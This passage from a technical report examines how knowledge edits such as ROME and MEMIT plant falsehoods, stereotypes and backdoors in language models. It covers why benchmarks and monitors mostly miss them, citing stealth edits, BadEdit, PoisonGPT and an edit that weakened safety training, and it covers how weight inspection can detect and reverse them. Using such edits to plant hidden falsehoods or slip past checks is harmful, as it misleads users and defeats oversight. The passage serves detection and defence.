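The algebra of the edit helps explain the difference. The share of a ROME edit that carries over depends on the overlap between the English key, *k₁*, and the key for the same fact in the other language, *k₂*:

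$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^T C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^T C^{-1} k_1}$$

α measures how much of the change the second language gets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In Llama-3.1-8B, α peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

A high α would not be enough, because the change also has to point in the right direction. Let *r₁* be the change that the edit makes to the output for the English key, and *r₂* the change that would be needed for the other language. The remaining error is *r₂* − α*r₁*. Verma and colleagues split *r₂* into a part along *r₁*, equal to γ*r₁*, and a part at right angles to it, *r₂*⊥. The relative squared error is then

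$$\frac{\|r_2-\alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

Making the English edit stronger or weaker can reduce the first term but not the second, which was large in every language and method tested. Training the model to represent the languages more similarly raised α substantially, but the edits carried over to other languages only somewhat better.

Training on synthetic documents seems to avoid this problem. Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods using only English text, and the model gave false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. Their model was much larger and their false stories were much more detailed, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But a person who speaks both English and Hindi could expose some weight edits by asking the same question in both languages.

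### Further training and smaller copies

Many people fine-tune a model before they use it, which changes the weights again. Youssef and colleagues cite indirect evidence that edits can survive this. The BadEdit method edits a model to plant backdoors, which make it produce an attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger phrase appears. Its developers found that these backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

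A false fact may be less durable than a backdoor. Ordinary training text rarely contains a secret trigger, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change the model's response to it. But text about a well-known subject may state the true fact and push the model back towards it. Han and colleagues argue that an edit to a base model would carry over to chatbots built from it, but in their main experiments they tested edited models without training them further.

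People also quantise models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. ROME makes small changes to nearly every entry of a matrix, and rounding could remove many of them. But the layer adds up thousands of products, so the rounding errors may largely cancel out, as they must for the model to keep the rest of its knowledge. None of the experiments above tested this by comparing an edited model with a quantised copy of itself.

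### Is editing a serious safety risk?

Youssef and colleagues argue in a position paper that editing language models poses serious safety risks, for four reasons. Editing tools suit malicious actors, researchers have already demonstrated harmful uses, hubs let people share altered models without verification, and users and institutions pay little attention to the problem. The harmful uses include planting falsehoods, stereotypes and backdoors, and weakening a model's safety training. Han and colleagues weakened Llama-3's safety training by editing one layer, which raised the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 2% to 58%.

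The position paper answers several objections, including the claim that editing damages models so badly that the results are useless. It argues that researchers have already fixed the worst failures. This argument is convincing for small numbers of edits.

Another objection is that editing adds no new kind of risk, because language models already produce falsehoods and biased text. Youssef and colleagues respond that edits can be more targeted, and that detectors based on systematic patterns might miss them. That is plausible for one false date or drug dose but less convincing for stereotypes. EditAttack found that inserting a single biased sentence changed answers on many other topics, which is the kind of pattern such detectors are meant to find.

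The paper's claim that editing performs well is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on efficacy, generalisation and specificity, the tests on which edits do best. Its evidence includes a 99.8% efficacy score for ROME in GPT-2 XL. Results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that editing is a poor way to make a model reason consistently from a detailed false story, and the translation results show that it can also fail when the language changes.

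A chatbot's operator can also make it say false things by adding a system prompt, which takes almost no effort. In the belief-depth tests, falsehoods given this way influenced related tasks far more than those inserted with AlphaEdit, but the model abandoned them when the researchers challenged it. Users can also manipulate models through their prompts. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) points out that specialised prompts still get harmful output from commercial models with many safeguards. But a prompt, unlike an edit, is not passed on when someone shares the model's weights.

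Falsehoods planted by fine-tuning on synthetic documents are copied along with the weights, and they hold better than those planted by editing. Generating the 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model, not counting training. Models typically began giving false answers to direct questions after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. They also tended to bring up the planted subject where the original model would not have. Editing is quicker and needs far less data. Youssef and colleagues cite a test in which MEMIT inserted ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter model in just under three minutes.

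For someone able to use either method, editing therefore takes less time and data but often gives a weaker result. The case for concern is stronger if it covers every unverified change to a model, and the position paper's proposal for verifying updates does include fine-tuning and adapters.

A shallow falsehood can still hurt someone. Han and colleagues give the example of a manipulated model that doubles the 4,000 mg maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol). They did not test whether anyone would follow such advice. But a person looking up a dose usually asks just one short question that names the drug, and edits work best under those conditions.

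## Why do benchmark scores barely move, and could a benchmark rule catch an edit?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and its score is usually the share that a model answers correctly. An edit to one fact changes so few of those answers that the score hardly moves. Tests of particular facts detect such edits much better, but someone has to choose the facts in advance. Most benchmark rules use general tests of ability, and some would never apply to a modified copy.

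### Scores before and after an edit

Chen and colleagues ran four benchmarks on Llama3-8B before and after single ROME edits. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, NaturalQuestions contains questions people typed into Google, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five edits of each kind. Each corrective edit replaced one of the model's mistakes with the true answer.

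| Llama3-8B | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| Planted falsehood | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| Planted stereotype | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| Corrective edit | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

The largest change after a planted falsehood was a fall of 1.28 points on BoolQ. Corrective edits lowered that score by 2.48 points, so a tester could not use these scores to tell malicious edits from corrective ones. The figures are consistent with about 500 questions per benchmark. If so, 1.28 points is six or seven answers, and the change on NLI is less than one answer.

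The GSM8K scores are implausibly high for a model of this size that had to reply with only a number, which suggests a problem with the scoring. If so, a stable score does not show that the edit left the model's mathematical ability intact.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *EditRisk-Bench* for ROME edits that planted misinformation in the same model. The BoolQ score fell from 62.2 to 61.1, NaturalQuestions from 33.0 to 31.9 and NLI from 85.2 to 83.9. This is only partly a replication, because their figures for planted stereotypes, including the standard deviations, are identical to those of Chen and colleagues.

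Inserting a hundred falsehoods can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert 107 ordinary CounterFact falsehoods into Llama2-7B, one after another. Accuracy went from 36.9% to 36.8% on four MMLU subjects and from 78.5% to 78.0% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. NaturalQuestions fell a little more, from 18.6% to 17.3%. MEMIT did far more damage when used the same way, cutting the NaturalQuestions score to 1.2%. But in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, MEMIT-style edits to a masked diffusion model caused no observable loss on six benchmarks, including MMLU.

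A few edits wreck a model on their own, and almost any benchmark then shows the damage. Yang and colleagues found 77 such edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7B among CounterFact's 21,919 records. They recommend checking for this kind of collapse by measuring perplexity on a small sample of ordinary text, which takes little compute. In the worst GPT-J case, accuracy on PIQA fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The perplexity check would not detect a normal edit. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Sri Lanka south of Australia, perplexity was nearly identical before and after.

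These collapses came mainly from a mismatch between ROME's code and its formula. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that making the code match the formula cut the highest perplexity among the collapse cases from more than 10,000 to 71 or less in all three models tested. A corrected editor therefore no longer produces the single edits that benchmarks catch most easily.

### The chance of hitting the edited fact

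Suppose that an edit changes the answers to a fraction *f* of all the questions someone might put to a model. A test of *n* randomly chosen questions misses all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-(1-f)^n \approx 1-e^{-fn}$$

MMLU has 14,042 questions, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. If *f* is one in a million, a random test of about that size has a 1.4% chance of including an affected question. The test would need about 693,000 questions for a 50% chance, and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

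The result depends heavily on *f*, which nobody has measured for a typical edit. If the edit affects one question in 100,000, the chance of a hit is 13%; if it affects one in 10,000, the chance is 75%. An edit to a famous subject, or one that spoils answers about many neighbouring subjects, has a larger *f* than a clean edit to an obscure subject. A stereotype edit probably has a larger *f* still, because it can change answers on many other topics.

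Real benchmarks are also not random samples of what people ask. MMLU consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, so it is more likely to include a standard fact of medicine or law than the location of a company's headquarters. For any particular edit, a question about the edited fact is either in the benchmark or not. The formula applies to a tester who doesn't know which fact someone changed.

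### One answer against the sampling error

A hit is still not enough for the score to reveal the edit. On a test of 1,000 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a different 1,000 questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the model's accuracy. For a model that answers 62.4% correctly, as Llama3-8B did on BoolQ, this is 1.5 points. The edit would have to spoil about 15 answers to move the score by one standard error. On all of MMLU, one answer is worth 0.007 points.

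Giving the original and the copy the same questions removes most of this error, because the choice of questions affects both models equally. But the edit's side effects can still hide the answer that matters. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, BoolQ scores after a planted falsehood had a standard deviation of 0.89 points across the five edits, or four or five answers out of 500, on questions that probably had nothing to do with the planted claims. Some answers also change from wrong to right, which offsets changes from right to wrong in the total score.

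The tester would therefore have to look at individual answers and notice that one is both new and false. A rule that sets a minimum total score does not require this. Mithril's comparison of PoisonGPT with the original model on ToxiGen had the same limitation.

### How narrow can a change be?

The calculation above assumes that a change can affect one prompt in a million and leave the rest alone. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically why this is possible. They study edits that contain a detector, a unit inside the network whose output is almost zero unless the hidden state is very close to one chosen in advance. While the detector's output is almost zero, the edit barely changes the model's output.

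Other prompts could set off the detector by accident if their hidden states were close to the chosen one. This is rare if hidden states vary in many independent directions, because the hidden states of two random prompts are then almost always far apart, and a simple boundary can separate one from nearly all the others. If hidden states varied in only two or three directions, many would lie close together.

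Sutton and colleagues measure this spread with a quantity called intrinsic dimension. For the hidden states *x* and *y* of two random prompts, it is

$$n(\delta) = -1-\log_2 P\big(\langle x-y,\;y\rangle \ge \delta\big)$$

With δ = 0, the probability in this formula is the chance that *x* reaches at least as far in the direction of *y* as *y* does. If it does, a flat boundary through *y*, at right angles to *y*, does not separate *x* from *y*. Other values of δ move the boundary. The formula is calibrated so that points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions have *n*(0) = *d*, and each additional dimension halves the probability.

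They then prove an upper limit on false activations:

$$P(\text{a random prompt sets off the detector}) \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1+n)}$$

Here *n* is the intrinsic dimension at a value of δ that depends on the detector's sensitivity. An intrinsic dimension of 19 limits the probability to about one in a thousand, and 39 limits it to about one in a million. The intrinsic dimension is typically much lower than the number of entries in a hidden state, but a moderate value is enough because the limit falls exponentially as *n* grows. These are worst-case limits. In tests on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba, detectors in the middle and later layers responded to virtually no other prompts from the same dataset.

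The guarantee does not cover ROME or MEMIT. Sutton and colleagues note that these methods slightly disturb the hidden states of every input. With ROME, this happens because other keys almost always have some overlap with the edited one. For most prompts the disturbance is too small to change which answer ranks first, and benchmarks usually record only whether that answer is right, so their scores barely move.

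An attacker also faces a trade-off between hiding a falsehood and spreading it. Sutton and colleagues designed their edits to change the response to a single prompt, so each edit would mislead only the few people who happened to use that prompt. A falsehood meant for the general public has to survive rewording of the prompt, as ROME's edits often do. That makes it easier to find for a tester who thinks to ask about the subject.

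### Questions about neighbouring subjects

Tests can detect more of an edit's effects if they focus on subjects similar to the edited one. Mao and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's scores on general benchmarks changed by about one point after ROME edits. But on questions chosen to check whether each edit left other knowledge unchanged, the model kept its earlier answer only 41.7% of the time.

The neighbour questions that Meng and colleagues wrote for CounterFact are one such test. If an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, for example, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's mother tongue.

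*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made this test stricter with CounterFact+, which puts the planted statement before each question. The prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". Naming the edited subject can make the model repeat the planted answer in the next sentence, as in the Louvre example. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-J still preferred the correct answer after a single edit.

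| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

Even the unedited model scores lower on CounterFact+, the stricter test, than on CounterFact, probably because a false statement just before a question makes any model more likely to give that answer. The edited models are therefore best compared with the unedited model, in the first row. ROME scores 4 points below it on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+. MEMIT scores only 1 point below it on CounterFact but 23 points below it on CounterFact+.

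To choose the neighbours, a tester must already know which subject and relation were edited, and what the true answer is. CounterFact+ also requires the planted answer, because the tester has to write it into the prompt. Researchers who made an edit can use these tests to measure its side effects, but the tests can't help anyone find an edit they don't know about. A tester who already suspects a particular falsehood can ask the model about it directly.

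Small samples of unrelated questions can be misleading. Yang and colleagues describe an edit that ruined GPT-2 XL, raising its perplexity from 68 to more than 6,000, yet the model got a perfect score for preserving unrelated knowledge. Another edit left perplexity unchanged but scored zero on the same test.

### Comparing the copy with the original

A tester who has the original model does not need to guess which fact changed, or even to know the right answers. It is enough to give both models the same prompts and see where they differ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, propose comparing the words that each model ranks highest. If *S_k* is the set of the original's *k* most likely next tokens and *S_k\** is the edited model's, the agreement is

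$$\frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

One experiment used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact falsehoods into Llama-3-8B in one batch. The usual neighbour score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but on the same questions, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original model's only 76.8% of the time.

On zsRE, the older test set, the usual score rose from 38.6% to 43.3% after 2,000 edits, even though the edited and unedited models agreed on the top token for only 46.0% of the questions. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason for such results. The unedited model's answer matched the dataset's answer in meaning for only about a third of the zsRE questions. For the rest, marking answers right or wrong could not show whether the edit had preserved what the model knew.

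These experiments used thousands of edits, and a single edit would change the top answer to far fewer prompts. Comparing probabilities could be more sensitive, because small disturbances change them even when the top answer stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests on a busy server, so the researchers repeated the request ten times per model and tested whether the averages differed.

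The method had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. AUC is the probability that a test ranks an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. A comparison based on 100 algebra questions from MMLU had an AUC of 0.878 and used thousands of times as many tokens. The method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers did not test knowledge edits, so the result may not apply to them. All the methods they compared had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weights. After one step, LoRA moved the weights of one model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. A ROME edit also has low rank, but it has to move the weights far enough to change an answer, so it might be easier to detect.

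This kind of comparison shows that something changed, but not what. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial model services for several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. The two providers that replied to questions about earlier suspected changes would not give details. Companies often change their software or hardware for ordinary reasons, so an alarm is weak evidence of tampering.

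The method therefore suits a copy that someone presents as identical to the original, such as PoisonGPT, because any systematic difference is suspicious. It is much less useful for a model openly labeled as fine-tuned, which should differ from its parent on many prompts. One planted falsehood would be hard to find among the legitimate changes.

### Would existing kinds of benchmark rule work?

A benchmark rule can catch an edit only if somebody runs the test on the edited copy and the test includes a question the edit affects. The second condition is harder to meet.

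Huynh and Hardouin imagined a model hub that tests every model before accepting it. The test would apply to modified copies, whoever made them. But a minimum benchmark score would have to be low enough to admit small or specialised models, so an edited copy of a good model would pass easily. The hub could instead require a copy to score close to its parent. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, corrective edits lowered BoolQ scores more than planted falsehoods did, so a tolerance wide enough to admit the corrective edits would also admit the falsehoods.

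Leaderboards rank models by their average score on several tests. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from 2023 to 2025, accepted models that users had modified, so edited copies could have been tested there. But a leaderboard covers only submitted models, and an edited copy would rank about as high as the original. A high rank might also make the copy more popular.

An early version of that leaderboard did include TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions about common misconceptions. One of those questions might cover a myth that someone planted. But a wrong answer to one question would lower the TruthfulQA score by at most 0.12 points, and the average over the leaderboard's six tests by at most 0.02.

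Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra duties for its provider. The criteria are meant to identify unusually capable or widely used models, and include size, training data, training compute, number of users and results on capability benchmarks. A planted falsehood changes none of these, so an edited GPT-J would look like any other GPT-J, a small model by current standards. The Commission would have no reason to examine the edited copy, and capability benchmarks would be unlikely to include the edited fact.

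**Required evaluations of the most capable models.** The same law requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The EU's code of practice for these providers concentrates on risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. Developers normally test their own models, so these tests would not cover a copy that a stranger later edits and uploads. They could cover a model that an employee had tampered with before release, but a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would not reveal that it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

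### What a list of important facts could protect

A hub or regulator could still maintain a better benchmark, made up of questions on subjects where a false answer would do serious harm, such as drug doses, vaccines, emergency procedures and how to vote. Its writers would need to decide which subjects matter and know the right answers, but they would not need to know which facts someone had edited.

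Such a test should work well for facts on the list. A model edited to mislead people who ask short, direct questions will usually give the same false answer to a tester who asks one. For instance, a model edited to double the maximum dose of acetaminophen, Han and colleagues' example, would fail a question that asks for the maximum daily dose. The test would also be fairly small, since five questions about each of 2,000 medicines would make 10,000 questions, fewer than MMLU has.

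A single false dose among 10,000 questions lowers the average score by only 0.01 percentage points, so the tester would have to treat each wrong answer as a possible sign of an edit. Unedited models make mistakes too, so it would help to concentrate on questions that the parent model answers correctly and the copy does not. Legitimate fine-tuning can also introduce errors. If it caused a model to lose 1% of its correct answers, and the parent got 8,000 questions right, the tester would have 80 answers to check. Checking them would still be useful, because a wrong dose is worth correcting whatever caused it.

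The list would need several wordings of each question, and versions in several languages, because an edit made in one language may have little effect in another. It would also need regular updates as medical guidance and election rules change. Keeping some questions private would make it harder to train a model on the answers. But the list would still miss a backdoor that needs a trigger phrase, or an edit that changes the answer to only one unusual prompt.

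The choice of subjects would limit the list more than cost would. Experts can agree on the maximum dose of a common painkiller, but many political claims have no answer that all sides would accept. And few people would think to include where a small company has its headquarters or what a local politician's record is.

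## Can an edit be found by inspecting the model itself?

Testing a model on a list of facts can catch an edit only if the edited fact is on the list. An inspector can instead examine the weights, which contain the edit whatever its subject. This is easy with the developer's reference weights to compare against. Without them, researchers have sometimes recovered the planted answer or undone the edit, but their success depends heavily on the model and the editing method.

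### Subtracting the original

The quickest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string computed from all the bytes in a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. If a copy's hash matches that of the developer's file, the two files are identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not what differs or by how much.

Subtracting the reference weights from the copy's weights shows where the copy was changed. After one ROME edit, the difference is zero in every matrix except one, where it has rank one. Ordinary training rarely produces this pattern. Full fine-tuning changes most of the matrices, usually with differences of high rank, and LoRA normally makes low-rank changes in many layers. A rank-one difference in only one MLP matrix is therefore a strong sign of an edit. MEMIT leaves low-rank differences in a few neighbouring layers.

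The difference can also reveal which subject someone edited. ROME's correction is Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, so multiplying it by *C* leaves Λ*k\**ᵀ, whose rows are all multiples of the edited key. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit added the row (0.4, 1.6), and *C* was diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Multiplying gives (1.6, 1.6), which points in the same direction as the edited key, (1, 1).

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extended this to batches of edits. The rank of the difference normally equals the number of edited facts, *N*. After multiplication by *C*, its rows are combinations of the *N* edited keys. The inspector runs a list of candidate subjects through the original model, records the key *k* for each, and scores it by

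$$\rho = \frac{\|V_N^T k\|}{\|k\|}$$

The columns of *V_N* are *N* perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the rows. A score of 1 means that the candidate's key lies entirely in that space.

With 100 MEMIT edits in Llama3-8B, the weight-based method's 100 highest-scoring candidates included 99% of the edited subjects, while comparing only the two models' outputs found 68%. Across three models and batches of 10 to 100 edits, the weight-based method found 93% to 100% of the subjects edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. It doesn't require the editor's exact *C*. For MEMIT, an estimate from 100 text samples was enough.

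To find the edited relation, Sun and colleagues looked for prompts on which the edited model had become much more certain of its answer than the original. On CounterFact, the correct prompt for a MEMIT edit ranked first in 35% to 57% of cases and in the top 20 in at least 94%. The method chooses both the subject and the relation from lists of candidates, so it can only find those that are listed. They also show that an editor can disguise which subjects were edited, although the weights still differ from the original model's.

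Corrections and falsehoods leave the same kind of trace, so a match does not show that the edit is harmful. Somebody still has to ask both models about the subject and check which answer is true.

### Conversion, rounding and further training

Hashes often differ for innocent reasons. Converting a model to another file format changes the bytes but does not necessarily change the weights. An inspector can check by loading both models and comparing their weights.

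Lowering the precision from a 32-bit format to the 16-bit format bfloat16 changes each weight by up to about 0.4%, so nearly every entry may differ from the reference. If the inspector knows which conversion the uploader used, they can remove most of these differences by applying it to the reference weights before subtracting.

If not, the edit has to stand out against the rounding errors, and its low rank helps. Suppose the errors behave like independent random noise with standard deviation ε. In GPT-J's matrix of 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, the square root of the sum of their squares is about 8,192ε. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions, and its largest rank-one component has a size of only about

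$$(\sqrt{4096}+\sqrt{16384})\,\varepsilon = 192\,\varepsilon$$

A ROME edit is entirely in one component, so it could stand out even if it were 40 times smaller than the total noise. Quantising to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible levels for each stored weight, which makes ε much larger and could hide a small edit.

Further training is harder to allow for, because the changes it makes are not random. The difference from the original weights then contains the edit along with everything the model learned in training. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the largest components of this difference correspond to newly learned behaviours. They built a monitor that records the range of values ordinary text produces along each component and flags anything outside that range.

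In nine setups with backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of uses of the secret trigger and less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In models trained to forget a topic, it detected 36% to 95% of questions about that topic. The experiments did not include fact edits. The monitor also reacts only when someone enters the trigger, so at best it would flag a planted fact when a user asked about it.

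In a newer approach, described in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of how the weights have changed. In full fine-tunes of a small model, the reviewing model found the type of backdoor that the researchers had designed the method to detect, but it found none in a LoRA adapter. The researchers leave larger models, backdoors chosen by other people and attackers who adapt to the method for future work.

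Further training can also remove an edit. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), full fine-tuning removes a much larger share of edits than LoRA or its variant DoRA, and edits made with AlphaEdit are especially prone to removal. Training on unrelated data made some previously failed edits work. An inspector therefore can't tell whether a planted fact is still active just from knowing that the model was fine-tuned after the edit.

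### Finding an edit in the largest components

The reference weights may not be available, for instance if the uploader doesn't name the parent model or if the parent was never public. An inspector can then examine the edited matrix by itself, using singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T$$

The vectors *u_i* and *v_i* have length one. The *u_i* are at right angles to one another, and so are the *v_i*. The number σ_i, called a singular value, gives the size of component *i*, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest.

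In the two-dimensional example, the matrix before the edit was the identity, whose singular values are both 1. After the edit, the singular values are 2.64 and 0.99. The row vector of the larger component is (0.18, 0.98), which is close to the row vector of the edit, (0.24, 0.97) when scaled to length one. Someone with only the edited matrix could therefore tell roughly what the edit had changed.

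Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reasoned that real edits should behave similarly, because a planted answer has to be strongly present in the matrix to override the true one. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) between ROME's corrections and the components of the edited matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component averaged 0.98. In GPT-J, the largest averaged 0.77 and the second largest 0.45. In Llama3-8B, no component averaged more than 0.37, and the edit seemed to be spread over several of the largest.

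### Undoing an edit without knowing what it was

If the edit is in the largest components, deleting them should remove it. Youssef and colleagues deleted the *k* largest components of the edited matrix. This takes no training and no information about the edited fact. The table shows the results for 310 single ROME edits, as percentages.

| Model | Original answer restored, k = 1 | Original answer restored, k = 15 | Planted answer still given, k = 15 |
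|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

The exact choice of *k* matters little near the top of the range. Picking the best value for each model would add at most 1.3 points to the third column, and the highest result would be 94.5%, in GPT-2 XL.

The method is better at removing planted answers than at restoring the original ones. The scores cover only the next token, so the rest of the sentence can still differ from the original. Llama3-8B originally completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". The completion was "soccer" after an edit and "for the New York Jets" after the reversal. In Qwen2.5-7B, an edit changed the creator of the BMW 5 Series to Nissan, and the model's answer was still Nissan after the reversal.

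Deleting a component also deletes whatever the original matrix did in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, this would be half the matrix, but in GPT-J it is 15 of 4,096 components. The damage seems small. On six standard tests, including MMLU, Llama3-8B models performed about as well after the reversal as they had with the edit in place.

The method removes useful edits along with harmful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only chosen edits by shrinking individual entries within the largest components. They made 100 ROME edits to Llama3-8B and tried to reverse 50 of them. The model then gave the original next token for 76% of those 50 facts and kept the edited token for 84% of the other 50. Deleting the components preserved only 31% of the edits meant to stay.

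A simpler method did at least as well in this test. It used AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts again, with the answers the model gave after the components were deleted as the new targets, and scored 76% and 91%. Both methods require the inspector to already know which facts to reverse.

### Naming the planted answer

Youssef and colleagues also built EditScope, a tool that identifies the planted object from the edited matrix. The model always receives the same five meaningless tokens as text, while a different edited matrix is inserted each time in place of the original. The researchers trained the other weights in that layer so that the model would output the planted object. For a matrix edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the correct output would be "Rome".

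EditScope was trained on 600 matrices, each with one edit, covering 20 relations. It was then tested on 300 new edits to the same relations and 330 edits to 11 relations that were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of edits for which it correctly identified the answer that ROME had inserted.

| Model | Relations used in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
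| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

This is impressive because the inspector supplies no question or subject. But the answer is only part of the fact, since "Rome" could be the new location of a tower or someone's new birthplace. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the relation, such as location or birthplace, from the matrix. With two possible relations, it was right 96.0% of the time in GPT-J and 92.4% in Llama3-8B. With 30, its accuracy fell to 57.2% and 26.6%, compared with about 4% for guessing.

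Whoever builds an EditScope detector needs an unedited copy of the model, because the training matrices all came from edits to that same model. With that copy, they could find an edit by subtracting the weights instead. EditScope would be more useful if it also worked on fine-tuned versions of the model, where subtraction gives a confusing result, but the experiments did not test this. The inspector also has to know which matrix to give the detector.

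### Which layer did someone edit?

In some models, the weight matrices alone are enough to identify the edited layer. ROME adds a multiple of the same row vector to every row of the matrix it edits. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these multiples have the same sign, so the edit pushes most rows in one direction and makes them more alike. Youssef and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of rows. In GPT-J, the average was 0.0002 before editing and between about 0.0016 and 0.0053 afterwards, depending on the relation in the edited fact.

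These numbers are tiny, but in the two GPT models they clearly separate edited matrices from the unedited matrices in other layers, so the inspector can use the model's own layers for comparison. PoisonGPT is a GPT-J model edited with ROME, one of the cases where this check works.

It fails on Llama3-8B. About half of the multiples there are positive and half are negative, so their effects on the average cancel out.

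### Other editors and larger batches

The main results are for ROME and its corrected version, r-ROME. Youssef and colleagues found that other editing methods leave very different traces. EditScope identified more than 99% of the answers planted with MEND in the two GPT models. For MEMIT, it identified 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B but only 66.2% in Mistral-7B. It almost always failed for AlphaEdit, identifying 1.9% in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama3-8B.

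The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit makes the planted answer less dominant than the other methods do. It also confines its changes to directions that stored keys rarely use, so the edit does not show up in the largest components. To restore the original answer in 64% of cases in Llama3-8B, they had to delete 2,162 components from each edited matrix, more than half of the total. When they checked that reversal does little harm to general ability, they deleted only 15.

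In some models, reversing a large batch of edits was less successful than reversing a single edit. A single MEMIT edit could be reversed in up to 75% of cases in Mistral-7B and 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 MEMIT edits were made together, the best setting restored 67% of the original answers in Mistral-7B, 47% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in GPT-J.

### How often would a clean model raise an alarm?

EditScope's training set contained only edited matrices, so the tool was never trained to report that there was no edit, and it would presumably report one even in a clean model. Youssef and colleagues therefore tried another way to distinguish edited weights from unedited ones. They had each model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages with between 0 and 15 of the largest components deleted, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced.

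The unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations on average, compared with 2.46 for edited versions. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. The deletions affect the edited matrices more strongly, but these are averages, and the researchers set no threshold above which a model would count as edited, so the test has no false-alarm rate. The comparison also used the original models as its unedited examples, not the fine-tuned versions that make up much of a model hub.

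Zhong and Raghunathan's results suggest that such a rate could vary widely. When they applied SVD to the weights of backdoored models without subtracting the base model's, detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others.

Even a low false-alarm rate would create a lot of work on a model hub. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 395,000 open-weight text-generation models in August 2026. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce almost 4,000 false alarms across the site.

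### Checking a list of suspect facts

Other detectors query the model about a particular fact and examine how it arrives at the answer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from the EditScope researchers, describes one that uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. An edited model is often unusually confident in the planted answer, and a simple classifier can learn to recognise this from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

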